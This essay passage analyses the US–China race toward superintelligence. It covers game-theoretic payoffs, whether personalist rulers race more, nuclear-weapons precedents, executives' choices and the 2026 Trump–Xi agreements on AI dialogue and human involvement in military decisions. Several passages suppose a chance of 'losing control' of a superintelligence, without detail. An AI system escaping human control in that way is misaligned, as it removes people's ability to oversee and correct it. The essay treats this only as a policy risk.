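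Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face what they call a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if the other did, and would race only because it expected the other to. For example, each state might get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

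A personalist ruler may be closer to 12 than an elected leader is. Katzke and Futerman fear that concentrated power would harm American democracy, but that concentration is no loss to a dictator who expects to hold the power himself. He should still fear war, loss of control, and the chance that his engineers would keep the system for themselves.

Even a ruler who cares only about survival may decide to race to build superintelligence. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision, but only if the American leaders could detect cheating.

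A ruler will choose restraint only if he believes that superintelligence would endanger him even if his own side built it, and that his rivals will hold back or he would find out in time if they didn't. If his engineers are too frightened to tell him the real risk and put the chance of losing control at 1 percent, he races. Even accurate advice may not persuade him to hold back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

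In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also deny that racing serves a state's own interests, arguing that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think and that it makes opponents more likely to race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, adds that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by dropping safety rules may not last. That is a good argument against racing for a gradual advantage, but it is weaker against someone who expects a sudden leap, because a lead of a few months could then be decisive.

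### Two bombs built by a democracy

The United States built the first atomic bomb and the first hydrogen bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely but, according to Emery-Xu et al., remained worried until the first test in July 1945.

The Americans began the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test in July 1945. Competition therefore explains the start of the project better than the decision to test, although the war with Japan continued. Secrecy also shielded that decision from most democratic checks. Most members of Congress didn't know what they were paying for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president that April.

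After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on the bomb to proceed in January 1950, and the United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952. A 1954 test at Bikini Atoll was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers predicted, and its fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

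Stalin and Truman made much the same choice, as the race model predicts for two leaders who both find losing intolerable. In Way and Weeks's data, personalist regimes start nuclear programs at a higher rate, but the difference comes mostly from countries outside the superpower race. Perhaps the rulers of those countries had more room to follow their own wishes. But the superpower race is a single case, and Stalin and Truman might have chosen similarly for other reasons.

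### When companies make the decision

American companies built the most capable AI systems of 2026, so their executives made many of the decisions that the race models attribute to states. In September Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also slowed some of its work and wrote that American competitive pressure should never justify recklessness.

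Foreign competition evidently left both men some choice, perhaps more than a company in second place would have, since a company in the lead can slow down a little and still be ahead. ABC News also reports that executives cite Chinese competition as a main reason to keep developing the technology despite its dangers.

The difference between personalist and institutionalized rule exists inside companies too. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but employees and investors forced it to take him back within days. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't remove him. Both executives still have to obey the law, and the government largely determines whether the law requires anything of them.

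Abiri argues that officials and companies in the United States and China use the AI race as a reason to avoid regulation. Executives gain freedom from oversight, and politicians get a simple story to tell. If he is right, some of the competitive pressure on rulers comes from people at home who benefit from describing the race as desperate. A legislature or a free press can question that description, but a dictator's subordinates may find it safer to repeat it.

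American policy also changed with the president. In 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Both men led the same democracy and faced the same rival, China, so neither regime type nor competition determined the policy.

### Trump, Xi and the agreements of 2026

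Trump said in September that "whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow its development. Axios reported that month that he considered a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needs. That would make safety depend on the president's own judgment, as it does under personalist rule. His rejection of "globalist" regulation at the Shenzhen summit in November is consistent with that view.

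He has nevertheless made agreements with Xi. After their September summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both governments expected to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

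The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions and that no such action should begin without human involvement. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026). Trump had also said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

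VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the White House put this in a statement and that the official Chinese summary echoed it. The 2026 agreement covers many more military decisions, but it is easier to deny or reinterpret.

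Human involvement may also mean little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer with thirty seconds to approve a strike may be unable to judge whether the machine is right.

Neither ruler has promised to develop AI more slowly. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for supremacy, and that the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit. A hotline and a rule about military decisions do not slow either country much, so a ruler can accept both while competing as hard as before.

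Xi, whom no colleague appears able to restrain, and Trump, who faces courts and elections, have taken similar positions. Both accept limited cooperation and refuse to give up the race. Competition could explain this, but so could Trump's relative freedom, since American presidents have wide discretion in foreign policy and he controls his party more than most. A prime minister with a fragile coalition would be a better test, but no such leader governs a country with a comparable AI industry.
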